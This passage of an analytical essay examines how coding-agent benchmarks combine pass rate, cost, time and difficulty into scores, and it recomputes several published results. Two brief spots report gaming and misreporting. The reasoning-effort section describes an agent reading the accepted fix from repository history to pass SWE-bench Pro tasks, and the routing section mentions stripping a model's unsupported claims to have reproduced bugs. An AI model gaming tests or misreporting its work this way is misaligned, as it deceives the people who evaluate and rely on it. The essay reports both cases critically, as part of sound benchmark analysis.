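Even this simple average involves choices about weighting. Each benchmark counts for a third, so one Terminal-Bench task counts twice as much as one FrontierCode task. If every task counted equally, Terminal-Bench would make up about 20% of the index. An agent's ability to explain a codebase also counts for a third, which is too much for a team that only wants bugs fixed and too little for one that mostly asks questions.

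An older comparison shows how much the weights can matter. A Japanese edition of the site's comparison page, Artificial Analysis' *Claude CodeとCodex*, gives results from version 1.3 of the index, in which Claude Code with Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 67. Codex led on the coding benchmark of that version, DeepSWE, by 69% to 60%, and on Terminal-Bench by 88% to 85%. If version 1.3 also used equal weights, Claude Code must have scored about 56% on the codebase questions and Codex about 44%. The tie then depends on the weights:

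| Weight on codebase questions | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 78.5 |
| One third | 67 | 67 |
| One half | 64 | 61 |

In version 1.4, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Codex* lists the same two models at the same effort settings with scores of 68 and 65, though they had previously tied at 67. In version 2.1, which compares newer models, Claude Code with Fable 5.2 leads Codex with GPT-6.2 Astra by 58 to 53. Both scores are lower than the older models', probably because the tests had changed. The site advises comparing scores only within one set of benchmarks.

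The index is still a reasonable summary because its three parts all measure how well an agent completes software tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* says that agents perform differently on the three kinds of work, which is why the site also publishes the separate scores. Readers who disagree with the weights can use those scores to calculate their own average.

### The balance score

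*LoCoBench-Agent* goes further and combines its comprehension and efficiency scores, *C* and *E*, using the harmonic mean:

balance = 2*CE* / (*C* + *E*)

The harmonic mean penalises agents with uneven scores. An agent with 0.80 for comprehension and 0.40 for efficiency gets 0.53, while one with 0.65 on both gets 0.65. A simple average would give them 0.60 and 0.65. The penalty makes sense if a low score on one measure makes a high score on the other less useful, as with a search tool that returns every relevant result mixed in with many irrelevant ones. It is harder to defend here, because the efficiency score mostly describes the code an agent writes and which files it reads.

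The formula also assumes that 0.60 means something comparable on both scales, and the researchers had changed one of the scales. They replaced each raw efficiency metric *M* with 0.40 + 0.50*M*. They say this allows "meaningful discrimination" between models, but it halves every difference between them. It also lifts the efficiency scores closer to the comprehension scores, so agents look more balanced than they did before. Since the rescaling is a straight line, anyone can undo it by subtracting 0.40 from the average efficiency score and dividing by 0.50:

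| Model | Balance score | Rank | Balance score without rescaling | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.6797 | 1 | 0.5703 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.6732 | 2 | 0.5636 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.6681 | 3 | 0.5483 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.6642 | 4 | 0.5198 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6635 | 5 | 0.5488 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.6595 | 6 | 0.5224 | 5 |

Without the rescaling of efficiency scores, Gemini drops from fourth to last and GPT-4.1 rises from fifth to third, even though the agents' behavior is unchanged. Gemini's efficiency score is 5% below Sonnet 4.5's with the rescaling and 14% below without it. For an agent at Sonnet 4.5's level, one more point of raw efficiency raises the balance score as much as 0.7 points of comprehension with the rescaling, or 2.5 points without it. The researchers did not base either trade-off on evidence about what developers need.

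The table also contradicts the researchers' claim that the best-balanced agents rank third or fourth in comprehension. By their formula, Sonnet 4.5 is the best balanced, and it ranks second.

*LoCoBench-Agent* recommends agents with high comprehension for security audits, agents with high efficiency where speed matters, and balanced agents for general work. This is sensible in principle, but an efficiency score that doesn't count time can't be used to choose an agent for work where speed matters.

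### Cost per success

Dividing cost by pass rate avoids arbitrary scales because the result is in dollars. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines the measure for a single problem. If attempts are independent, and each costs *C* on average and succeeds with probability *R*, it takes 1/*R* attempts on average to get a correct answer, so the expected cost is *C*/*R*.

Baseline results in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) show how this works for coding agents. The study ran four configurations once each on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One was Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the smaller Haiku 4.5 for subagents. The others were mini-SWE-agent with Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M3 or Qwen-3.5 Plus.

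| Configuration | Pass rate | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 76.67% | $0.520 | $0.679 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Sonnet 4.6 | 74.33% | $0.554 | $0.745 |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M3 | 72.67% | $0.365 | $0.502 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | 65.67% | $0.102 | $0.156 |

Qwen has by far the lowest cost per success, although it solved the fewest tasks. The most expensive configuration costs over five times as much as Qwen, while the best pass rate is only 1.17 times Qwen's, so price determines the ranking. Claude Code would have to cost about 12 cents per task to match Qwen's cost per success.

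An agent that passed 1% of tasks at a tenth of a cent per attempt would do better still, at 10 cents per success. But its user would get 99 wrong changes for every right one and have to work out which was which. Cost per success is a sound measure only if failures can be recognised for free and do no harm beyond the price of another attempt.

It also matters whether cost is divided by pass rate for each problem or for a whole benchmark. Suppose an agent always solves one task and never solves another, at $1 an attempt. Its overall pass rate is 50%, which gives $2 per success. But the first task costs $1 to solve, and no number of attempts will solve the second. Zellinger and Thomson (2025) make this objection in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, pointing out that repeated attempts at the same question don't reliably produce a correct answer, so a model's overall accuracy can't be treated as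 its chance of success on each try.

Erol and colleagues' definition partly avoids this by using a separate success rate for each problem, estimated from several attempts. A problem the model never solves then has an infinite cost, so they add a human expert as an alternative and use whichever is cheaper for each problem. They assume the expert nearly always answers correctly and estimate the expert's cost from typical pay and the time a problem takes.

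With that fallback, the best model depends on the task. Erol and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. On two-digit addition, the small Llama-3.1-8B cost $0.000048 per problem, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost $0.019, about 400 times as much. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, o1 with the human expert would cost $2.85 per problem, compared with $15.33 for Llama with the expert. Llama with the expert costs more on AIME because Llama leaves so much of the work to the expert, and dividing a model's cost by its pass rate doesn't count the cost of that work.

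### Putting a price on errors

Zellinger and Thomson put that cost into the formula directly. They define the *price of error* as the amount a user would pay to avoid one wrong answer. The expected total cost of a task is then

total = cost per task + error rate × price of an error

The full version also sets a price for each second of waiting and each question the model declines to answer. With two measures, the price of an error is all that is needed to combine them, and each buyer can set their own price.

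For the four configurations above, the expected total cost per task at several error prices is:

| Configuration | $1 per error | $3.80 | $10 | $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | $0.75 | $1.41 | $2.85 | $12.19 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Sonnet 4.6 | $0.81 | $1.53 | $3.12 | $13.39 |
| mini-SWE-agent, MiniMax-M3 | $0.64 | $1.40 | $3.10 | $14.03 |
| mini-SWE-agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | $0.45 | $1.41 | $3.54 | $17.27 |

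Two configurations have the same total cost when the difference in their cost per task equals the difference in their error rates times the price of an error. Qwen and MiniMax-M3 have equal total costs when an error costs ($0.365 − $0.102) / (0.3433 − 0.2733), or about $3.76. For MiniMax-M3 and Claude Code, that price is about $3.88. Qwen is the best choice below $3.76, MiniMax-M3 between $3.76 and $3.88, and Claude Code above $3.88. Mini-SWE-agent with Sonnet 4.6 is never the best choice, because Claude Code dominates it.

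The other three are all on the frontier, but MiniMax-M3 is less useful. It wins over such a narrow range because it lies almost exactly on the straight line between Qwen and Claude Code, so a random mix of those two would do nearly as well at the same cost. The formula never selects a configuration below the convex hull at any error price, even for a team that can't mix agents.

The same formula shows what error price is implied by ranking on cost per success. Qwen has the lowest cost per success, $0.156, so its cost equals $0.156 times its pass rate, and every other configuration costs more than $0.156 times its own pass rate. Choosing the lowest cost per success therefore gives the same winner as choosing the lowest total cost when an error costs $0.156, or about nine seconds of work by an engineer who costs $60 an hour. At that wage, Claude Code becomes the better choice once a failure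 takes about four minutes to deal with.

Zellinger and Thomson conclude that people who use models for meaningful work should usually pick the most powerful one, because mistakes cost far more than tokens. They tested three reasoning models and three others on 500 hard mathematics questions. The reasoning models were the better buy once a mistake cost more than one cent, according to the paper's abstract, or 20 cents, according to its detailed analysis. When they priced waiting time at up to $5 a minute, that threshold rose to about $10.

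Coding agents can cost dollars per task, so the advice doesn't automatically apply to them. Among the four configurations, it works if "most powerful" means the highest pass rate, but not if a buyer judges quality by price, because the most expensive configuration had the second-highest pass rate.

### Where the price comes from

The hard part is estimating the price. Zellinger and Thomson work through an example for medical diagnosis. They take $500,000 as the average cost of a malpractice suit, assume that two thirds of suits follow a real error, and estimate one suit per 100,000 diagnoses and one error per 100:

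$500,000 × (2/3 × 1/100,000) / (1/100) ≈ $333

They also put the price at about $1,000 in the same section and at between $100 and $1,000 later. The calculation includes only legal payouts, not the harm to the patient, so the true price is probably much higher.

A software team could make a similar estimate. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of an agent's wrong changes, each taking ten minutes at $90 an hour, and the other 20% reach users and cost $500 each to fix. An average error then costs 0.8 × $15 + 0.2 × $500 = $112, so Claude Code's 11-point lead over Qwen is worth $12.32 per task, far more than its extra cost of 42 cents. If automatic tests catch every mistake within seconds, an error might cost only a few cents, and the lead would be worth much less than the extra 42 cents.

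Using one price for all errors is a simplification. A change that fails an automatic test does much less damage than one that looks finished and breaks something a month later, so an agent with a slightly lower pass rate could cost less to work with if its failures are more obvious. The formula also leaves out the cost of mistakes that the benchmark's tests miss, such as the forgotten background job in the session-timeout example.

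Putting a price on time can change which design is the better choice. In the earlier comparison of search designs, semantic search with Gemini 2.5 Flash was 5.6 points more accurate than delegated search and 8 cents cheaper per question, but 223 seconds slower. If a developer's waiting time is worth $1 a minute, the extra wait costs $3.72, and semantic search is worth it only if a wrong answer costs more than about $65. This break-even figure is rough because the times are medians and a developer who does something else while the agent works loses less.

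### The price magnifies small differences in pass rate

If each error costs $50, one percentage point of pass rate is worth 50 cents per attempt, about what an attempt with Claude Code costs. When errors are expensive, differences in pass rate that could easily be chance therefore become the main reason for choosing one agent over another.

Hu and colleagues also ran the same four configurations three times each on two other sets of tasks, the 200 remaining in SWE-bench Verified and 100 from the harder SWE-bench Pro that were chosen to favour expensive tasks. The table shows averages for the three configurations that were on the frontier in the first set, and the error price above which Qwen stops being the best choice.

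| Tasks | Qwen-3.5 Plus | MiniMax-M3 | Claude Code | Qwen stops winning at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 Verified, one run | 65.7%, $0.102 | 72.7%, $0.365 | 76.7%, $0.520 | $3.76 |
| 200 Verified, three runs | 67.2%, $0.116 | 75.2%, $0.461 | 75.0%, $0.546 | $4.31 |
| 100 Pro, three runs | 45.0%, $0.128 | 60.0%, $0.869 | 54.3%, $0.907 | $4.94 |

On the other two sets, MiniMax-M3 passed at least as many tasks as Claude Code for less money, so it dominates Claude Code and wins at every price above the threshold. The results on the first set suggested the opposite. MiniMax-M3's pass rate on the 200 Verified tasks ranged from 71.5% to 78.0% across its three runs, so we can't tell from either result which agent is more accurate.

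The break-even price for Qwen is steadier, staying between about $4 and $5 on all three sets. A team whose errors cost 50 cents can safely choose Qwen, and a team whose errors cost $50 can safely rule it out. The second team should still run more tests before choosing between MiniMax-M3 and Claude Code.

### Area under the curve

*SWE-Effi* (Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues, 2025) builds the budget into the score. It plots the share of tasks solved against the amount of a resource used per task, and measures the area under the curve up to a limit. It gives four separate scores, with limits of 2 million tokens, $1, 30 minutes of local CPU time and 30 minutes of model time.

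In effect, a solved task that uses *r* of a resource with limit *B* scores 1 − *r*/*B*, and a failed task scores 0. The combined score is the average over all tasks. With a limit of $1, a fix that costs 20 cents scores 0.8, and one that costs 95 cents scores 0.05. A fix that uses the whole budget scores the same as a failure, but few buyers would value it that way, because a correct fix that costs a dollar is usually still worth having.

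Fan and colleagues tested five scaffolds with three models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Their best results came with the model Qwen3-32B, and the winner depends on the resource:

| Scaffold with Qwen3-32B | Tasks solved | Token score | Cost score | CPU-time score | Model-time score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 48% | 46.7 | 47.1 | 30.3 | 29.9 |
| AutoCodeRover | 38% | 37.1 | 37.0 | 37.9 | 33.1 |
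| OpenHands | 34% | 22.7 | 26.3 | 32.7 | 30.7 |

Agentless uses fewer tokens and costs less than AutoCodeRover, but it takes more CPU time because it generates many candidate fixes and runs tests on them. The researchers turned off parallel processing to make the times comparable, whereas a company would probably run the tests in parallel and wait much less.

A combined score depends as much on the limit set for a resource as on which resource is measured. Agentless used an average of 678 seconds of CPU time on the tasks it solved, and AutoCodeRover used 5.5 seconds. With a limit of one hour instead of 30 minutes, Agentless would lead by about 39.0 to 37.9. The limits on tokens and cost, by contrast, are generous, and Agentless used so little of either budget on the tasks it solved that its token and cost scores are almost the same as its pass rate.

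AutoCodeRover's lead on model time is doubtful. Agentless's solved tasks took an average of 151 seconds of model time. Under a 30-minute limit, that should give a score of about 44 instead of the reported 29.9, which would put Agentless ahead. The researchers may have used a different limit from the one they describe. The two agents' pass rates also differ by only five tasks out of 50, which could be due to chance.

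A bigger weakness is that the scores leave out the resources agents use on failed attempts. Fan and colleagues found that failures usually use more resources than successes. AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o-mini used an average of 328,000 tokens on a failure and 25,000 on a success. Its token score is 11.9, almost the same as its 12% pass rate, so the score doesn't reflect the tokens used on the 88% of attempts that failed.

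### Who should choose the weights?

The strongest argument for a single combined score is that somebody has to choose an agent. A company that picks a default agent weighs cost against quality even if nobody writes the weights down, and a stated formula lets colleagues see and question those weights. Software that searches for the best settings also needs a single score, because it can't work towards two goals without a rule for trading one against the other.

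But the publisher of a leaderboard doesn't know its readers' costs. Of the same four configurations, one is best for a team whose tests catch every mistake and another is best for a team that works on payments, so a single published ranking can't suit both. Artificial Analysis similarly says that a higher score on its index doesn't mean an agent is best for every workflow.

A single score is best justified when it answers one buyer's question using that buyer's own prices. It is also harmless when every sensible weighting leads to the same choice, which a leaderboard's maintainers can check before publishing the score. On *LoCoBench-Agent*, a weighted average of the two published scores ranks Sonnet 4.5 first unless comprehension gets more than about 76% of the weight, in which case Gemini ranks first. This threshold is more informative than a balance score of 0.68 because it shows how strongly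 a buyer must favor comprehension to change the choice.

When the best configuration depends on the buyer, a leaderboard can publish a table showing the range of prices per mistake over which each configuration wins. Zellinger and Thomson recommend calculating the best model for a range of prices when the true price is uncertain, and note that the same model often wins over a wide range of them. For the first 300 tasks in the study by Hu and colleagues, the table would have only three rows, and a team would only need to know whether a mistake costs it more or less than about four dollars.

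## What do averages over difficulty levels hide?

Benchmarks usually average pass rate and cost over all their tasks, so two agents with very different strengths can end up with the same scores. Suppose a benchmark has 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% at $0.50 | 10% at $4.00 | 74% at $1.20 |
| Agent B | 80% at $1.00 | 50% at $2.00 | 74% at $1.20 |
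| Easy tasks to A, hard tasks to B | 90% at $0.50 | 50% at $2.00 | 82% at $0.80 |

Agents A and B have the same average pass rate and cost, but A dominates on the easy tasks and B on the hard ones. Using A for the easy tasks and B for the hard ones beats using either alone.

The tie also depends on the mix of tasks. If 10% of a team's backlog is hard tasks, A passes 82% of the backlog at an average cost of $0.85, while B passes 77% at $1.10, so A is better on both measures. If 40% is hard tasks, A passes 58% at $1.90 and B passes 68% at $1.40, so B is better on both. A benchmark that publishes results for each difficulty level lets a team recalculate the averages for its own mix of tasks.

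### Sending each task to the right agent

Reaching 82% requires knowing which tasks are hard. If a router sends a share *e* of each group to the wrong agent, the pass rate falls to 82 − 16*e* percent and the cost rises to $0.80 + $0.80*e*. A router that is wrong a quarter of the time still gets 78% at $1.00, not counting the cost of running the router. A router that guesses at random is back at 74% and $1.20.

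Issue reports often don't show how hard a task is. Son, Yoon and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Router* that one report may require only a typo fix while a similar one requires changes to several modules. Their router runs a cheap model for a few turns, then uses the record of those turns to decide whether to switch to an expensive model. They prove that an ideal router never does worse with this extra information, and does better whenever those turns are informative, but a trained router can still misinterpret them.

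It's also unclear how often real agents differ the way A and B do. In *Scrouting*, NS, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) compared published results for individual tasks on three benchmarks. The strongest model had also solved about 94% of the tasks that weaker models solved on SWE-bench Verified, 91% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 77% on SWE-bench Pro. No router they trained to pick a model for each task reliably passed more tasks than always choosing the strongest model. The best routers ranged from 0.6 points worse to 1.0 point better, differences small enough to be due to chance. When one model solves nearly everything the others do, routing can barely raise the pass rate, but it can save money on tasks that a cheaper model can solve.

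NS and colleagues then built a system to do that. A small model explores the codebase and writes notes, software removes any unsupported claim to have reproduced the bug, and a router chooses one of four models to write the fix. On 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the system solved 159 at $0.23 per solved task, while Claude Opus 4.6 alone solved 158 at $1.27. But the router sent 263 of the tasks to the cheapest model, Kimi K2.5, which also solved 159 when it was given all 266 with the same notes. The saving came from a cheap model being nearly good enough for these tasks, and had little to do with recognising the hard ones.

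### LoCoBench-Agent's flat scores

*LoCoBench-Agent* publishes its results at four difficulty levels based on codebase size. Comprehension stays between 0.705 and 0.746 for every model at every level. The table shows the percentage change from the easy level to the expert level, with a plus sign for improvement:

| Model | Comprehension, easy | Comprehension, expert | Change, recalculated | Change, published | Change in efficiency |
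|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7393 | 0.7458 | +0.9% | +0.9% | −2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.7351 | 0.7312 | −0.5% | +2.6% | −0.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.7240 | 0.7282 | +0.6% | +0.6% | +0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7114 | 0.7301 | +2.6% | −0.3% | +0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7169 | 0.7219 | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.7111 | 0.7055 | −0.8% | −0.8% | −0.2% |

The overall averages don't show that Sonnet 4.5's lead over Sonnet 4 shrinks from 0.024 at the easy level to 0.001 at the expert level. Two of the published changes in comprehension also don't match the scores above them. Sonnet 4's gain of 2.6% seems to be in Sonnet 4.5's column, which makes Sonnet 4.5 look like the most improved model when its score fell.

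The researchers conclude that agents handle large codebases remarkably well. They suggest that large projects may even help agents because their documentation is better and their structure is clearer, but they didn't test this.

It isn't clear that the expert codebases are large. The main text defines the levels as ranges, with easy tasks at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens and expert tasks at 500,000 to a million. The appendix lists single sizes of 10,000, 50,000, 200,000 and a million, so a codebase of 50,000 tokens is easy by one definition and medium by the other. Neither definition fits the published project sizes well. A line of code is typically around ten tokens, but the largest project, with about 41,000 lines, would need 12 tokens per line to reach 500,000, and the median project, with 5,800 lines, would need 86. The C program from the sample session described earlier is an expert task,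 yet it has 11 files, the fewest of any project in the benchmark.

The agents also behaved much the same at every level. Sonnet 4.5's average session grew the most, from 11.4 turns to 13.1, while Gemini's got slightly shorter. Either the agents didn't need to explore more in the larger projects, or the scripted follow-up messages largely determined how long a session lasted.

The comprehension score, which doesn't include a test-pass rate, could also stay flat while agents did worse. Several of its metrics cover only the files an agent modified, so a tidy change to one file scores about the same whether the rest of the project has ten files or a hundred.

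Some of the metrics within the score moved in opposite directions. Five of the six models scored lower on memory retention at the expert level than at the easy level, and five scored higher on execution success, which rewards using many kinds of tools. Sonnet 4's execution success rose from 0.743 to 0.843, enough to account for its entire gain in comprehension, as the average of its other four metrics fell slightly.

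Flat scores can also mean that the model has already reached the test's maximum score. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 at five levels of reasoning effort on two tasks and got the same score each time. The model already got full marks at the default setting, so more effort could not raise its score. One task initially showed 29 points out of 31, but the researchers traced the two missing points to faults in their own checker. On that task, the highest setting still cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest.

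*LoCoBench-Agent*'s scores barely change across its difficulty levels. To show that agents understand large codebases as well as small ones, the benchmark would need a measure that drops when an agent fails. The paper cites an earlier benchmark on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 29% to 3% as the input grew to a million tokens.

### Estimating difficulty from results

Difficulty labels based on human judgment, like those based on codebase size, can be wrong. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) studied 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified and found tasks that no agent solved, even though human annotators had rated them easy and they needed only small fixes. In one, from the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent tried to stop a value from changing, while the accepted fix let it change but kept the program from saving the new value. An average over the easy tasks would mix this one with tasks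 that nearly every agent passes.

The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, estimates difficulty from the results themselves. It gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty *b*, and predicts the agent's chance of passing as

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

An agent's chance of passing a task is 50% when its ability equals the task's difficulty, 88% when its ability is two units higher, and 12% when it is two units lower.

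Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so the model estimates them together:

1. Start with a guess for every θ and *b*.
2. Use the formula to predict the chance of a pass for each agent on each task.
3. If an agent passed more tasks than predicted, raise its ability. If agents passed a task more often than predicted, lower its difficulty.
4. Repeat until each agent's predicted number of passes matches its actual number, and the same holds for each task.

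Only the difference between θ and *b* matters, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. A task that every agent fails has no finite difficulty, so software needs an extra assumption to place it on the scale.

*SWE-bench Verified*, a page from the Stanford lab AIMS, applies the model to 67,000 results from 134 agents on all 500 tasks. The lab fitted the model to 80% of the results and tested it on the rest. If one pass and one failure are drawn at random from the test results, the model gives the pass the higher predicted chance of success 94.1% of the time. One number per agent and one per task therefore predict most outcomes.

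The model improves on a plain average by placing agents and tasks on the same scale. *CWE-bench* (2026), a security benchmark, fitted it to results from 250 tasks that every agent attempted four times. The strongest tier of agents had a predicted 77% chance of passing the task of median difficulty, and the weakest tier had a 42% chance. The strongest agent was more likely to fail than pass on 66 of the tasks (uncertainty range 48 to 78).

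The difficulty parameter *b* covers everything that makes agents fail a task. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) notes that it can reflect overly strict tests, infeasible requirements and noise, while the ability parameter θ can reflect the quality of the scaffold. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) splits ability into one part for the model and one for the scaffold, and this version predicted results on four coding benchmarks about as well as the standard one. If that holds, researchers could estimate how a known model would do in a known scaffold without running the pair. However, on CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Code brought large gains with Opus 4.5 but not with Opus 4.1, which suggests that these estimates will be wrong for some pairs.

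The model would not show the difference between agents A and B. When every agent attempts every task, it assigns the same ability to agents with the same number of passes. A and B both passed 74 tasks, so the model would predict that each passes 85% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. More generally, it assumes that an agent with higher ability is more likely to pass each task, so it can't represent one agent being better at easy tasks and another at hard ones.

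The Stanford result and the heavy overlap between the tasks that different models solve both suggest that such reversals are uncommon on SWE-bench Verified, but neither rules them out. A predictive model can get most results right just by identifying the tasks that nearly every agent passes or nearly every agent fails, while still missing reversals among the tasks in between.

### Skipping hard tasks understates cost

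The Rasch model is also the basis for testing agents only on tasks of middling difficulty, as Ndzomga recommends. The amount that one result reveals about an agent's ability is

*I* = *P*(1 − *P*)

which is highest, at 0.25, when the agent has an even chance of passing. At a 30% or 70% chance it is 0.21, and at 10% or 90% it is 0.09. When almost every agent fails a task, another failure reveals very little. In Ndzomga's tests, the tasks with pass rates between 30% and 70% reproduced the full benchmark's ranking with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.82 for random sets of the same size and 0.64 for the hardest tasks.

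The hard tasks contain much of the cost, though. Srinivasan and Menzies calculated the average cost of an attempt on their 48 SWE-bench tasks:

| Past pass rate | Tasks | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 20 | $4.38 |
| 30% to 70% | 27 | $2.59 |

The hard tasks cost 1.69 times as much. Someone who tested an agent only on the middle group and scaled the result up to the whole benchmark would typically underestimate the true cost by 20.4%. The underestimate was about 17% on CORE-Bench Hard and only about 1% on the USACO programming contests.

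This doesn't undermine the case for using mid-range tasks to rank agents by pass rate. Ndzomga advises publishing rankings rather than raw scores from the smaller set, and considers the method unsuitable when absolute performance matters. The savings may be greater than the paper estimates, because it assumes that cost falls in proportion to the number of tasks. At the prices in the table, keeping only the middle group removes 44% of the tasks but about 56% of the cost.

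A frontier needs costs as well as ranks, and skipping the hard tasks distorts costs more for some agents than for others. Agents such as GPT-5 and Kimi K2 spend very different amounts on tasks they fail, so leaving out the hard tasks makes the agents that keep trying look more efficient than they are.

The method can go badly wrong when agents have different strengths, as A and B do, because the formula for *I* assumes that an agent has one ability. If their results were typical of past agents, the easy tasks would have a pass rate of 85% and the hard ones 30%, so a filter from 30% to 70% would keep only the hard tasks. B would then seem to dominate A, although they tie on the full benchmark.

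A simple remedy for the cost problem is to choose one set of tasks for comparing pass rates and another for estimating cost. When Srinivasan and Menzies used mid-range tasks for the first and a small random sample for the second, the typical SWE-bench estimate was within 1% of the true cost, but the sample underestimated cost by about 15% on SciCode. Ndzomga leaves SciCode out of the main results because only four of its 65 tasks are in the middle group.

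### Does more reasoning pay off on hard tasks?

It makes sense to vary reasoning effort by task, since extra reasoning on an easy task is probably wasted. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks at several effort settings. Two of the benchmarks, Terminal-Bench (89 tasks) and a 44-task sample of SWE-bench Pro, involve agents.

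Higher effort wasted a lot of money on easy tasks. On the SWE-bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest setting tested, and the number of model calls roughly doubled. Turning reasoning off didn't reliably save money either. On the tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, running without reasoning took 21.5 calls on average, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

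There is less evidence that high effort makes agents fail tasks they would otherwise solve. GPT-5.6 Sol lost eight Terminal-Bench tasks and gained five when it went from the second-highest effort setting to the highest (McNemar test, *p* = 0.58). Sun and colleagues found such reversals about as common as chance would produce.

Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort on SWE-bench Pro came from looking up the accepted fix. The benchmark's copies of the projects can include the history of later changes, and GPT-5.6 Sol read the accepted fix on 16% of the tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest setting. Its pass rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3% between those settings. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the pass rate was 59.1% at both settings. With 44 tasks, a moderate real benefit could still have gone undetected.

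Sun and colleagues recommend starting every task at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if a check fails. Compared with always using the highest effort, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. Four of the eight models passed more tasks this way but cost more. The comparison favours retrying because it allows a second attempt, which the fixed setting doesn't get. It also relies on the benchmark's own check to spot failures, and few teams would have such a check for a new feature.

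Results on harder work are mixed. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) ran Claude Code with two models on difficult repository tasks at three effort settings, for a total of 150 runs. With Opus 5, the cost per solved task rose from $0.75 at low effort to $1.89 at the middle setting and $3.62 at the highest, and low effort was on the frontier. With Sonnet 5, the middle setting dominated the highest. All six runs that timed out and all four that produced no change were at the two higher settings. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as coworkers in an organisation, moving from low to the highest effort raised the pass rate by 26.3 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 13.5 points for GPT-6.2 Astra. The studies used different benchmarks and models, so they can't show whether task type explains the disagreement.

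A forum post by the maintainer of a coding tool, *Should coding-agent benchmarks report task shape, not only aggregate Pass@1?*, does split results by type. It compares two effort settings, High and Max, on the benchmark DeepSWE:

| Type of task | Tasks | High | Max | Cost of Max relative to High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes with a limited scope | 7 | 64.3% | 57.1% | 2.53 times |
| New features | 95 | 70.2% | 74.6% | 2.43 times |

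Overall, Max raised the pass rate from 69.4% to 72.7% and the cost from $3.47 to $8.39 per task. That is about $149 for each additional success, so Max is worth using for every task only if a failure costs more than that. The author suggests High for small fixes and Max for rewrites and migrations. The 7.1-point drop on small fixes amounts to half a task out of seven, and the author acknowledges that seven fixes are far too few to show that Max is harmful.

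## How much improvement is left?

The remaining improvement depends on the reference point. On HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard, which uses 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest pass rate, at 72%. Its headroom, the improvement still possible, is 28 points when measured against a perfect score and zero when measured against the best result on the leaderboard. Neither figure predicts how much better next year's agents will be.

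### Distance to the best current agents

*LoCoBench-Agent* estimates the remaining improvement at about 5–10%. The researchers describe this as the gap between the frontier and the models below it, and expect agents to close it by exploring more selectively. They give no calculation for this figure. Later in the paper, they use the same range for a different quantity, the gain that companies miss by using one agent for every kind of work.

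The gap is smaller in the published scores. Sonnet 4.5 dominates four of the other five models, and the table shows how much each would have to improve to match it.

| Model | Comprehension | Efficiency | Balance score | Balance score without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.5% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
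| GPT-4o | 1.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

No gap on the published scales reaches 5%. Only the gap for GPT-5's balance score falls in the 5–10% range, and only without the researchers' rescaling of the efficiency metrics. A percentage gap between scores on an invented scale depends heavily on how the scale is built.

A gap to the frontier can also appear when a new model is added, even if the agent itself hasn't changed. Without Sonnet 4.5, every other model except GPT-4.1 would be on the frontier and have no headroom by this measure. Adding Sonnet 4.5 puts GPT-5, Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o behind the frontier. The gap doesn't measure how far the frontier itself could move, because it is always zero for the models on it.

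An imaginary agent that matched the best of the six models on each of the nine metrics would score 0.774 for comprehension and 0.683 for efficiency. Those scores are 5.5% and 7.9% higher than Sonnet 4.5's, which is close to the 5–10% range. The researchers don't describe this calculation, and such an agent may be impossible to build. For example, GPT-4.1 had the best memory retention and the worst dependency traversal, so whatever helped it on one metric may have hurt it on the other.

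### Distance to a perfect score

A perfect score stays the same when a new model comes out, but it is a fair reference point only if an agent can pass every task by doing good work. OpenAI checked this for SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

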